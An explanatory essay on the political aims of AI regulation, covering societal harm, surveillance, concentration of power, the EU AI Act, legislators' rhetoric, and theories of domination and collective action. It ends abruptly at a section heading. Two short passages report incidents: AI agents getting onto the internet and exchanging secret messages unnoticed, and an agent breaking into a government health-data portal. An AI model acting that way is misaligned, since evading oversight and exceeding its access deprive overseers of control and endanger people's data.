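# Political aims of AI regulation beyond individual harms: societal control and concentration of power

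## What kinds of harm does AI regulation address besides harm to individuals?

AI regulation consists of the laws, treaties and official rules that govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it protects individuals from harm, such as a bank's software turning down a borrower because of her race or a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm. Some legislators also want it to protect elections, courts and public debate, to stop governments from using AI to watch and steer whole populations, and to stop a few companies or officials from gaining power that nobody else can check. These political aims are harder to write into a statute than protections for a borrower, partly because an individual victim may never come forward.

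Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They sort AI harms into six kinds: disinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. One kind of harm can affect several groups, as when a deepfake (a fabricated image or recording) of a political candidate injures the candidate and misleads voters. They discuss concentration of power under economic harm rather than as a separate kind, describing the fear that automation will concentrate wealth and power among a few private actors. They also include it among the factors they want lawmakers to weigh when designing any rule.

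### Individual, collective and societal harm

Another way to sort harms is by whose interest suffers. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. By this definition, a candidate who loses a fair election is not harmed, because the setback is not wrongful.

Individual harm is damage to an identifiable person's interests, such as a wrongful arrest or an unfair refusal of a loan. Collective harm is damage to the interests of a group of people, who may be strangers to one another. Smuha treats it as the sum of the harms its members suffer. Societal harm is damage to an interest that a society holds in common, such as fair elections or the rule of law (the principle that officials, too, must obey the law and answer for breaking it). It can be serious even when no single person can show much loss. Usage varies; the National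 Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective Societal Risks*, for instance, combines "collective" and "societal" in one phrase for the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

Face recognition at a demonstration can produce all three kinds of harm. The software measures a face in a picture, compares it with the faces in a database, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It reports a possible match when the score passes a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people the police are looking for but also produces more false matches. For example, the police of a mid-sized town might film a march and run the footage through such a system.

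If face recognition software confuses a marcher with a wanted burglar and officers arrest the marcher, the harm is to an individual, and courts can deal with it because there is a plaintiff and somebody to sue. Two American cases show this, though neither began at a march. In Kentucky, police jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued a detective whom he accuses of relying on a face match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the suit go ahead in November because the constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes a man who told police he had been more than 300 miles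 from the crime. He was arrested in 2023 and the lawsuit came in June 2026, so the remedy is slow.

An AI system's errors may fall mostly on one minority. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the algorithm British police used to search their national database after a crime. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people whose faces were not in the reference database, so any match had to be false. At a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm returned a false match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects, rising to 9.9 per cent for Black women. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the algorithm put the right person at the top of the list in only about 92 per cent of searches for people who were in the database, compared with nearly all of them when no threshold was set.

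The person at risk from a false match is someone in the police files, who may have been nowhere near the march. She may well never learn that her picture came up on a list of candidates. The collective harm is one that a single member of the group cannot see but that shows up in the group's statistics.

Better engineering and careful police work can reduce it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both inspect every match by eye. The ministry has also bought a new algorithm that, at some settings, shows no significant difference between groups. In London, where live cameras scan passers-by, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. These totals do not show who was wrongly flagged in the other ten.

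Face recognition can cause harm even when it identifies people correctly. In Moscow, the authorities used it to find and arrest a man who had held a peaceful one-man demonstration in the underground. The European Court of Human Rights, in its notice *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2023), reported that Russia had violated his right to respect for private life and his freedom of expression. In the judgment itself, *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the judges went beyond his own case and held that arresting peaceful protesters in this way is "capable of having a chilling effect" on free expression and assembly. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, describe a chilling effect as people changing what they do because they fear the consequences.

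In the imagined town, people hear that the police have a list. Fewer of them come to the next march, and after a year or two nobody organizes one. There has been no wrongful arrest and no skewed error rate, and most of those who stay home could not name anything the police have done to them. The harm is societal because even residents who never marched have lost something, since nobody now objects in public when the council closes the library. Whether this happens in real places is an empirical question. The 2026 conference paper *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* reports that Chinese cities with more face-recognition capacity have fewer protests, but this is a correlation.

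The collective harm to the town is partly the sum of many small losses to the people who stay at home out of fear. It also includes the effects on residents who never meant to march and on a council that no longer hears complaints.

Smuha also uses face recognition to illustrate a societal harm of a different kind, unequal treatment. Everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, whether or not a camera ever scans them, and a biased system damages that interest as well as wronging the people it misidentifies. Smuha gives two other examples. Manipulating voters with messages tailored to their personal data can corrupt an election even for people who never saw the messages, and using software in public offices weakens the rule of law when the responsible officials cannot judge its results. Better software would fix the bias in face recognition, but legislators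 could not solve the quiet town's problem that way. It might make matters worse there, because people who want to protest without the police knowing their names have more to fear from a system that always recognizes them.

### Power, checks and concentration

A march is also one way for people without public office to oppose those who hold it. This connects societal harm to the other major concern in AI regulation, the concentration of power.

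Power is the ability to make decisions that other people have to live with. Mayors and landlords both have some. A check on power is anything that can stop or undo such a decision, or impose consequences on the person who made it, such as a court, an election, a newspaper, a rival firm, a civil servant who refuses an order, or a public protest. Concentration of power means that fewer people hold a growing share of power and face fewer checks. Both conditions are necessary. If two neighbouring towns merge their police forces, one chief replaces two, but power has not become concentrated in the full sense as long as the same courts and councillors can still hold that chief to account.

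Concentrated power can be entirely lawful, so the objection to it has to rest on something besides illegality. The law lets a handful of central bankers set interest rates for a whole country, and a company can come to dominate a market because customers like its product. Sometimes people want power to be concentrated, as when one authority takes charge in an epidemic. But being lawful doesn't make concentrated power acceptable, because whoever controls the legislature can often make a power grab legal before carrying it out.

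The objection to concentrated power usually rests on a lack of accountability, meaning that the people in charge do not have to explain themselves to anyone who could impose a consequence. It can also rest on a lack of competition, when nobody can run against them, compete with them or leave. Sometimes the objection is that nobody can reverse the arrangement later. Central bankers do fairly well by these standards. They serve fixed terms and testify before legislators, economists regularly criticize them in the press, and parliament can rewrite their mandate.

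The town with the cameras does worse, even if its council approved them by a proper vote. If the police alone decide whose face goes on the watchlist, and publish nothing, there is little accountability. If people who dislike the cameras are afraid to protest against them, the cameras have weakened one of the checks that might have removed them. Irreversibility is probably the most serious of these defects. A society can tolerate an unaccountable official for a while, and correct almost any other mistake, as long as it keeps the means to remove him.

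### The laws and how to read them

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the law that comes up most often in debates about these aims. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state. It bans a short list of AI practices, sets duties for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and adds separate duties for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products.

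The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, also from 2024, is a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The convention binds only the states that ratify it, and states outside Europe may join.

In the United States, the relevant statutes are state laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and impose civil penalties on those that don't. Curl and Rozenshtein judged in March 2026 that the two laws were becoming a de facto national standard for catastrophic AI risks. They classify both under security threats, separately from any concerns about political power.

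The articles of an EU law contain its binding rules, such as what a company must do, what an authority may do, and what the fine is. The recitals come before the articles and give the legislators' reasons in numbered paragraphs. Judges use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself or override an article. A treaty's preamble has much the same role. Legislators often state their political aims most fully in the part that does not bind. For example, one recital of the AI Act warns that live face recognition by police can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from assembling, but the rule that restricts the police, and the limits of that rule, are set out in an article.

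Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal, and almost no EU law can begin anywhere else. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council of the European Union, made up of national ministers, must then approve the same text. (The Council of the European Union is separate from the Council of Europe.) Parliament's committees amend the draft before the full chamber votes on its position, while the Council works out its own. Negotiators from all three institutions then bargain in private until they reach a compromise, which Parliament and the Council each put to a final vote. For the AI Act, this took from April 2021, when the Commission published its proposal, to the spring of 2024.

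The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power to do so, and the AI Act rests mainly on the power to keep the single market working. Smuha recounts that the first European environmental laws had the same legal basis, because the treaties of the time contained no power over the environment. This legal basis helps to explain why texts on the Act mention democracy alongside trade. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary of the report that two of its committees adopted on the draft, lists the protection of democracy and the rule of law as a purpose of the law, and mentions the free movement of AI-based goods and services across borders in the next sentence.

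Those committees also wanted to ban real-time remote biometric identification (recognizing people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) in all publicly accessible spaces. The final Act lets police use it in some cases. A committee report is good evidence of what some members of Parliament feared, but not of what the law requires.

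## What do legislators mean when they say they want to prevent an AI-controlled society?

The full European Parliament debated its committees' draft of the AI law in Strasbourg on 13 June 2023, the day before it voted. In the verbatim record, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian from the centre-right European People's Party group, said the law came down to the question "what kind of society do we actually want to live in?" She wanted one in which AI helps democracy. Hardly anyone could have disagreed, because she did not say who might use AI against democracy. Other legislators have said whom they suspect, and not all name the same people.

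"AI-controlled society" is shorthand for legislators' fears, not a quotation. It can mean a government using AI to watch, rank, predict or steer its population. It can also mean a few companies or their owners gaining power over an economy or a political system because they control the technology. Or it can mean AI systems making decisions that people can no longer correct or reverse. Josh Hawley (2026), a Republican senator from Missouri, came close to the phrase in the headline *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, but he goes on to blame "technocratic oligarchy", which is rule by people.

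### Governments that watch and rank people

Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal and former interior minister, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, were the European Parliament's rapporteurs for the AI Act, the members who drafted Parliament's position and negotiated for it. Tudorache spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in the second half of 2022. The transcript, CSIS's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, ends with a question about what success would look like in ten years. Tudorache hoped people would feel at ease in a world full of AI. He contrasted this with countries where AI is "used to control society, to control citizens", and where governments sort people into boxes for their own purposes.

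He did not name those countries in that answer, but he named China in the Strasbourg debate when he rejected mass surveillance, social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them worse for it) and predictive policing (using software to forecast crimes or offenders). "That's what China does, not us," he said.

Marcel Kolaja, a member of the Czech Pirate Party, asked his colleagues to think about their own countries rather than China. He asked whether they would give the worst politician in their country control of a system that records where everyone walks and whom they talk to. His argument applies even without any present abuse, because a worse government could inherit the cameras a decent one installed. Benifei said that remarks by some European interior ministers, including Italy's Matteo Piantedosi, worried him, and that face recognition in public spaces put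 the democratic stability of European countries at risk.

The legislators put a version of this fear into the finished Act. In *Recital 28*, which the European Commission publishes online, they write that people can misuse AI and that it can provide "novel and powerful tools for manipulative, exploitative and social control practices". They say such practices should be banned because they contradict the Union's values, including human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law. Article 5 bans social scoring and several other uses.

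The recital does not define "social control" or limit it to governments, so an insurer that scored its customers' private lives could be practising it too. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, nonetheless uses the phrase in its guidance *Prohibited practices*, where it tells companies that Article 5 covers "social control or surveillance practices", adding surveillance to the recital's list.

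### Companies and their owners

Benifei had used similar language a year before the Strasbourg debate. In *Artificial intelligence must benefit humans*, a statement by the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) Group of 3 May 2022, he said that the group wanted to avoid "turning Europe into a surveillance society with the help of AI". His two examples were biometric recognition in public spaces and the surveillance of workers. The police are the most likely users of biometric recognition in public, but employers usually carry out the surveillance of workers, so his "surveillance society" included private power as well as the state.

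The occasion was a vote on a report about AI by a special committee that Tudorache chaired. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was its rapporteur. The resulting resolution was a non-binding statement to the Commission and the member states of what Parliament wanted. It passed by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), an official summary.

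The committee had raised concerns about both governments and companies when it finished its work that March. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*, a reprint of Parliament's press release, gives the members' view that authoritarian regimes use AI to control and rank their citizens, while dominant technology platforms use it to learn more about each person. They thought such profiling endangered democratic systems as well as individual rights. In the resolution, they asked that public research money not fund mass surveillance or social scoring, and that competition law be reformed to deal with new monopolies. They also wrote that the strictness of a rule should depend on the "individual and/or societal risk" of a use of AI.

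The text containing these warnings also dealt at length with Europe falling behind China and the United States. Voss himself cared at least as much about catching up. In the 2023 debate he complained that the proposals for the AI Act were often driven by fear, and asked how Europe could reach the top of the field that way. The 2022 vote shows that a large majority was willing to endorse warnings about control, but it is much weaker evidence of what those members would give up to act on them.

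Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, linked concerns about the state and companies more bluntly on 14 June 2023, when Parliament adopted its position on the Act. In Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies*, she said that AI must work for people, society and the planet, "and not for surveillance states or tech capitalism". She could point to a ban on biometric mass surveillance to address the first concern. For the second, she offered binding rules to make models like ChatGPT trustworthy, safe and unbiased, which a company could obey without losing any power.

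Her complaint has since become standard on the European left. On 22 October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, said that a handful of companies "control data, algorithms and computing power that shape our economies and our democracies". In the S&D Group's *S&Ds on AI governance*, he also asked the Commission to bring back the AI Liability Directive, a withdrawn proposal that would have helped people claim compensation for harm done by AI but would not have changed who owns the computing power.

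In the United States, the fear of private control crosses party lines. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, ranks it first among AI's dangers. In *What We Need to Ask Ourselves About AI*, Sanders (2026) warns of "an unaccountable global oligarchy" and asks whether democracy can survive when a few multibillionaires have so much influence over the nation's economic and political life. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, shares his concern about billionaires. He told the National Conservatism Conference that AI, on its present course, only entrenches people who are already the most powerful in the world (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5*, 2025).

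Hawley went further on 4 June 2026, at a gala held by the conservative think tank American Compass. He said that AI, left to itself, "will gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen" (*Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, 2026). He told Republicans to choose between being the party of the boardroom and the party of the "covenant", by which he meant the worker, the family and the small town. Sanders argues mainly from inequality, whereas Hawley argues from religion and the dignity of work. In an op-ed five days later, Hawley wanted to restrain people in Palo Alto and did not mention police cameras or intelligence agencies.

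### Machines beyond human control

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Sanders defining superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate "beyond our control". Casar wanted Congress to ban "AI systems too powerful to control". Both statements present the AI itself as the danger, regardless of who owns it.

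Recent events prompted Sanders and Casar's proposal. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites a July incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. The company took nearly two weeks to notice.

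Some Republicans share this fear. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. On the same day, another pair of legislators responded to much the same incidents by proposing prison sentences of up to twenty years.

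European legislators were slower to take up the idea. Benifei opened the 2023 debate by mentioning warnings that sentient algorithms might wipe out humanity, which he said often came from the big technology companies. He said Europe had been working on existing risks rather than futuristic ones. But in October 2026, his group opened its statement on AI governance by saying that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health-data portal by itself.

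Robert Ace Barbers, a Philippine congressman who chaired the House committee on dangerous drugs, raised this fear before either of them wrote a bill about it. On 9 May 2023, he called for a law creating a "superbody" to protect the public from AI. In BusinessMirror's *Creation of AI regulation superbody pushed* (2023), he relied on press reports that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had worked at Google, thought AI could kill humans and that there might be no way to stop it. Later, as his term was ending, Barbers urged the next Congress to create an AI regulator, but he now gave a human threat as the reason. BusinessWorld reported that he wanted a "watchdog" against "unscrupulous individuals, like foreign propagandists".

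### Speakers who mean more than one thing

Barbers changed his meaning over time, while Sanders can change his within a paragraph. His *Guardian* op-ed *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, written while President Trump was seeking to block state AI laws by executive order, begins with the fear that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. Sanders then asks whether Americans are comfortable letting Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and a few others shape the future without democratic oversight. Later he quotes Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, predicting a surveillance state in which "citizens will be on their best behavior" because somebody is always recording them.

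A surveillance state would normally be run by a government, but in his next sentence Sanders asks whether every phone call, email and text will be available "to the owners of AI", which would make companies the watchers. The op-ed ends with HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Another Sanders piece, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, combines the state and the company in the phrase "huge surveillance corporations".

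Combining these dangers can make sense, because one can lead to another. A company may sell its surveillance tools to a government, and owners who answer to nobody may take risks with machines that they do not understand. Sanders and Casar describe such a sequence when they say that they want "to stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". But the oligarchs would lose their power along with everyone else if the machines really escaped human control, whereas an oligarchy that succeeded in controlling them would have highly capable machines at its service.

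The difference matters most for remedies. In his *Wall Street Journal* article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders discusses lost jobs, surveillance, deepfakes, the power of billionaires and human extinction, and proposes one measure for all of them, a federal moratorium on new data centres until strong national safeguards are in place. A moratorium would slow the growth of computing power, which might buy time against machines that nobody can control. It would not remove the cameras from the town whose residents have stopped marching, because face recognition already runs on existing computers. It might even help the largest companies, which already have data centres, against rivals that still need to build them.

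A legislator worried about the town would limit what its police may do and let a court enforce the limit. One worried about the companies would look to competition law, taxation or public ownership. But public ownership gives the state control of the technology, which is what the town had reason to fear. Breaking up a large developer could leave several smaller ones racing to build a more dangerous system. Kolaja's question about the worst politician also applies to the agency that Sanders and Casar want, which would monitor the most advanced AI systems in the country.

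Hawley's headline has the same ambiguity, since it could mean that AI itself will be in control. He resolves this at the end by quoting C. S. Lewis's warning that the conquest of nature becomes "the conquest of some men by other men". By "AI will control us", then, Hawley means control by people in Silicon Valley.

### Legislative purpose and campaign talk

All of these people are politicians, and some were seeking votes, so their statements are not equally good evidence of what a law is for.

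Recital 28 of the AI Act is the strongest of these sources. Parliament and the Council both approved it, and it gives the reason for particular bans in the same law, so it is good evidence that legislators wanted to stop social control. But it is weak evidence that this was the purpose of the Act as a whole. Recital 1 gives the whole law a single-market aim (European Union, 2024), and the Act's second legal basis concerns personal data and is not a general power to protect democracy.

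The rapporteurs negotiated the Act's text, and some of what they said in speeches matches changes to it. Benifei told Parliament that it had added democracy and the rule of law to the interests the Act protects, and had banned more practices than the Commission proposed. Amendments are harder to dismiss as rhetoric than slogans are, but party statements about them still need checking. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, said in his group's release that the bans on biometric mass surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing had not been in the Commission's proposal. Yet Tudorache had told an audience at CSIS that the proposal already restricted biometric technology in public spaces, with exceptions for the police.

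Tudorache also changed his emphasis within that one conversation. When he described how the Act would work, he focused on individuals, explaining that it would not regulate a system "as long as your AI does not affect the interests of individuals". He expected 80 to 90 per cent of AI to escape regulation, and he wanted companies to check their own compliance. He spoke of AI that controls society later, when his host asked about the distant future. Benifei's emphasis varied too. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release of May 2023, he stressed citizens' trust, legal certainty for businesses and innovation.

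By December 2023 there was a deal on the Act, which Tudorache defended by saying that it offered strong safeguards "against any abuses of technology by public authorities". The European Parliament press release that quoted him also listed the cases in which police could use live biometric identification. His statement is reliable evidence of what he wanted the Act to achieve, but a generous description of the compromise.

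The gap between what legislators say and what becomes law is usually wider in the United States. A senator can announce a bill without having persuaded anyone else to vote for it, so the announcement doesn't show how much support the bill has. Hawley also has a political reason to seek attention. In January, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described him as a potential 2028 presidential contender who was betting that children's safety, job fears and rising costs could turn his party against Big Tech.

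He can be both ambitious and sincere, and he may have noticed what voters already think. His op-ed begins in Festus, Missouri, where the city council approved a $6 billion data centre over the objections of residents who had packed a school gymnasium. A few weeks later, voters removed every council member who was up for re-election. Promising such voters protection from "tech oligarchs" is campaigning, but the promise may also be why a bill eventually passes.

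A better test is which of Hawley's aims reach a vote. The legislative success he reports in the op-ed is the GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee passed by 22 votes to 0 in April 2026. It would impose criminal penalties on companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm. The bill protects individuals from harm but does nothing directly about the concentration of power. Witnesses to individual harm are much easier to find than witnesses to oligarchy. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself after months of confiding in ChatGPT, had told their story to the subcommittee that Hawley chairs.

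## Why might protecting every individual's rights still fail to protect society?

Laws against individual harm usually depend on someone coming forward, as the Raine family did when they spoke to Hawley's subcommittee. Smuha argues that this approach fails when AI damages something a society holds in common. It may be that nobody complains, and those who do may have no right that covers the society's loss.

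### Harms without a complainant

People often don't know that an AI system has treated them unfairly, because companies and public offices seldom explain how their systems work or even say that they use them. Smuha calls this the knowledge gap. Those who do find out may decide the damage is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. One misleading advertisement does a voter very little harm, for example, but a million of them might swing an election. Others have agreed to the practice in exchange for a free service, which weakens their own case and that of anyone who wants to sue on their behalf. Smuha calls this the egocentrism problem, because people who share their data think about what they personally stand to gain or lose.

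Even a determined claimant would struggle to prove who caused a societal harm, because it tends to appear years later and many separate uses of AI contribute to it. Suppose a benefits office uses software to recommend which applications to refuse. One firm supplied the model, another supplied the data, a manager set the targets, and an official with a large backlog accepted the recommendation without much thought. Dozens of other offices did the same. If officials across the country gradually become unable to explain their decisions, the rule of law has suffered, but no single refusal caused it. An applicant who wins her appeal gets her benefit, but the office can keep using the software for everyone else unless the court rules on the system itself.

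### Consent on behalf of strangers

The usual legal response to the misuse of data is to give people more control over their own data. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people see, correct and sometimes erase what an organisation holds about them, and companies often rely on their consent to use it. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen (2021) argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that more individual control would not address the main reason powerful technology companies collect data, which is to learn how groups of people behave and apply the results to anybody who resembles the group, including people who never gave them any data.

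In Viljoen's example, the police photograph Adam's tattoo while he is in custody and add the picture to an FBI collection. An imaginary company, TattooView AI, uses the collection to build software that links tattoos to gangs. The police then use the software to pick out and detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. In this version, a stronger right for Adam would protect Ben too, because Adam would probably refuse to let anyone use the picture.

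Viljoen then changes the example so that Adam is a former gang member who regrets his past. He posts the picture on a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels it as a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. TattooView AI buys the website. Adam has agreed to everything and the company uses his picture as he wished, but the police still detain Ben.

Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical, and the relation between Adam and Ben horizontal. Data law deals mainly with vertical relations. The horizontal relation connects two populations, the people whose pictures went into the software and the people whom the police judge by it. Ben cares about what the police infer from his tattoo, regardless of whose picture the inference came from. If Adam deleted his picture, the company could use another man's.

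The people who consent to data collection can be a tiny fraction of those it affects. As Viljoen recounts, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected data directly from 270,000 people who had downloaded an app. Through their Facebook connections, it obtained the profiles of about 87 million users, or roughly 320 per app user.

A court could still help Ben by ruling that a tattoo is not a good enough reason to detain anyone, but he would need rights of his own because he cannot rely on Adam's. Viljoen proposes that democratic institutions decide which uses of data about a population are acceptable. She does not want to stop all such uses, because the same horizontal relations can be valuable. For example, one person's genetic test may help relatives detect a disease early. That benefit would disappear if every relative could veto the test, so a collective decision is easier to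 defend here than more individual vetoes.

### How a small change can stop a protest

Viljoen's example ends with Ben in police custody, where he at least knows that something has happened to him. The town whose residents stopped marching may have nobody like him. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) helps explain how a protest can disappear when almost nobody has changed.

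He mainly discussed riots, but meant the model to cover strikes, voting and other decisions between two options whose drawbacks or benefits depend on how many people choose each one. Joining a riot becomes safer as it grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one participant. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before she does, so someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone.

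Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will join a protest once a certain number of others are protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting, and the person with threshold 1 joins. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and the crowd grows this way until all 100 are protesting.

Now suppose the police put up a camera, and the person with threshold 1 becomes slightly more nervous and wants to see two protesters before joining. The person with threshold 0 still starts protesting, but nobody joins, because two people are now waiting for two protesters and the other 97 are waiting for larger crowds. Granovetter simply replaced one member of the crowd with another, and a camera is one way such a change could happen.

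The one person the camera affected now needs one more companion than before to join the protest, and no court would award him much for that. The other 98 who stay out have the same attitudes as the day before, and the police have not threatened any of them. But they have lost a protest they would have joined, and the council does not hear from them. If a judge added up the damage each of them could prove, the total would be close to zero.

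Granovetter also wrote the process as an equation. Let *r(t)* be the share of the crowd that has joined by step *t*, and let *F(x)* be the share of people whose threshold, measured as a percentage of the crowd, is *x* or lower. Then *r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*, and the protest stops growing when *F(r) = r*.

The model makes the strong assumptions that people have only two options, weigh costs and benefits rationally, and know how many others have joined. It also assumes that they respond to everyone in the crowd, friends and strangers equally, and that nobody leaves after joining. The model does not explain where the thresholds come from.

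A protest that depends on an unbroken sequence of thresholds is also very fragile. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 gathering at random from a large city where thresholds are spread evenly. Just over half of these crowds would have no rioters or only one, because by chance they would include nobody with a threshold of 0 or nobody with a threshold of 1. One person staying home with a cold could therefore stop a protest as easily as one person being deterred by a camera. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to such gaps, presumably because someone who joins on impulse can restart the sequence.

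Small changes can have large effects even without a hand-picked gap in the thresholds. Granovetter tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25 per cent. When he increased the standard deviation (how widely the thresholds vary) past about 12.2, the final number of rioters jumped from about six in a hundred to nearly all. He did not work out what happens if everybody becomes slightly more cautious, but his equation covers that case. With a standard deviation of 12.5, nearly everyone joins if the average threshold is 25, but only about four in a hundred join if it is 26.

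Face recognition might do more than raise thresholds slightly, because a large crowd no longer offers much safety if the police can identify marchers from a recording afterwards. In the same model, adding one bold person could also set off a march or a riot, so a society does not always lose something it should want when a crowd fails to form.

### Power that nobody has used

Kolaja feared what a worse government might do with the cameras it inherited. The philosopher Philip Pettit has spent decades developing an objection that applies even if no such government takes office. It is based on the Roman contrast between a free person and a slave.

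In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) holds that an agent, whether an individual or a body such as a company, dominates a person in a choice when it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. The agent can interfere by removing one of the person's options, replacing it with a worse one (for example by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Having this power is enough for domination, even if the agent never uses it.

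His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. She can speak only because the employer allows it. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit gives the Roman version, in which a master is so gentle and gullible that his slave can do almost anything. The Romans still regarded the slave as unfree because he had a master.

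In Pettit's view, such a power is a serious wrong only when it extends to the basic liberties, the choices people must be able to make to flourish in their society, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house. People have enough security when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The law must define these liberties but need not always enforce them, since social norms and the prospect of disgrace can also restrain the powerful.

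Critics think this makes domination far too common. A strong man could injure his weaker neighbour, and a carer could injure a patient, but it would be odd to call them both dominators for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018, revised September 2025) discusses this as the problem of "cheap domination". One answer is that being physically able to harm someone is not enough to dominate them. If a carer would reliably lose her job and go to prison for hurting a patient, she does not have the power to do it at will.

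This answer also helps distinguish real limits on power from good intentions. A police force or an AI company that promises to behave well can still change its mind. The police have less power when a judge must approve each search, or when an inspector can examine their records and punish misuse. Pettit and his allies go further and deny that self-regulation by the powerful reduces domination at all.

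In his paper, Pettit responds to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more serious complaint is about being another person's inferior. According to Pettit, Kolodny believes this kind of inferiority exists only between human beings, and only if they are aware of it in some way. Domination fits secret surveillance better, because people can live under the power of a ministry or a company for years and learn of it afterwards.

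In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) uses the title phrase for automated systems that people use to exercise power over others, by largely determining what those others may know, what they may have and what options they get. He asks how strongly such power can affect a person, how much of her life it covers and how many people are subject to it. Power that barely affects each person can still matter if it reaches enough people.

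Lazar's example is an evenly divided electorate. Suppose a million people plan to vote, half for each candidate, and a platform can persuade one in 200 of the first candidate's supporters to switch. Then 2,500 people change sides and the second candidate wins by 5,000 votes. Each of the first candidate's supporters was very unlikely to switch, and those who did could hardly prove that the platform had decided their vote.

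Lazar argues that good results are not enough to justify power of this kind. The people exercising it must also follow fair procedures and have the authority to use it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, health authorities hoped to use smartphones to trace the contacts of infected people. Contact-tracing apps could work properly only with a Bluetooth protocol developed by Google and Apple, and the two companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. They may have struck the right balance between privacy and public health, but Lazar objects that the choice belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

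He accepts that using power can sometimes do enough good to outweigh such objections. In an emergency, it might be right to use the companies' system while also making sure that elected governments decide next time.

*Digital Domination* (2025) applies Pettit's idea to AI companies and concludes that they already dominate both individual users and political communities, because they can influence people and elections without proper accountability, whether or not anyone means to interfere. This stretches Pettit's definition, under which influence is interference only when it removes, replaces or misrepresents an option. Honest persuasion does none of these. A company that ranks search results can mislead people or hide things from them, so the conclusion may well be right, but it depends on that power and not on influence in general.

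### Remedies from environmental law

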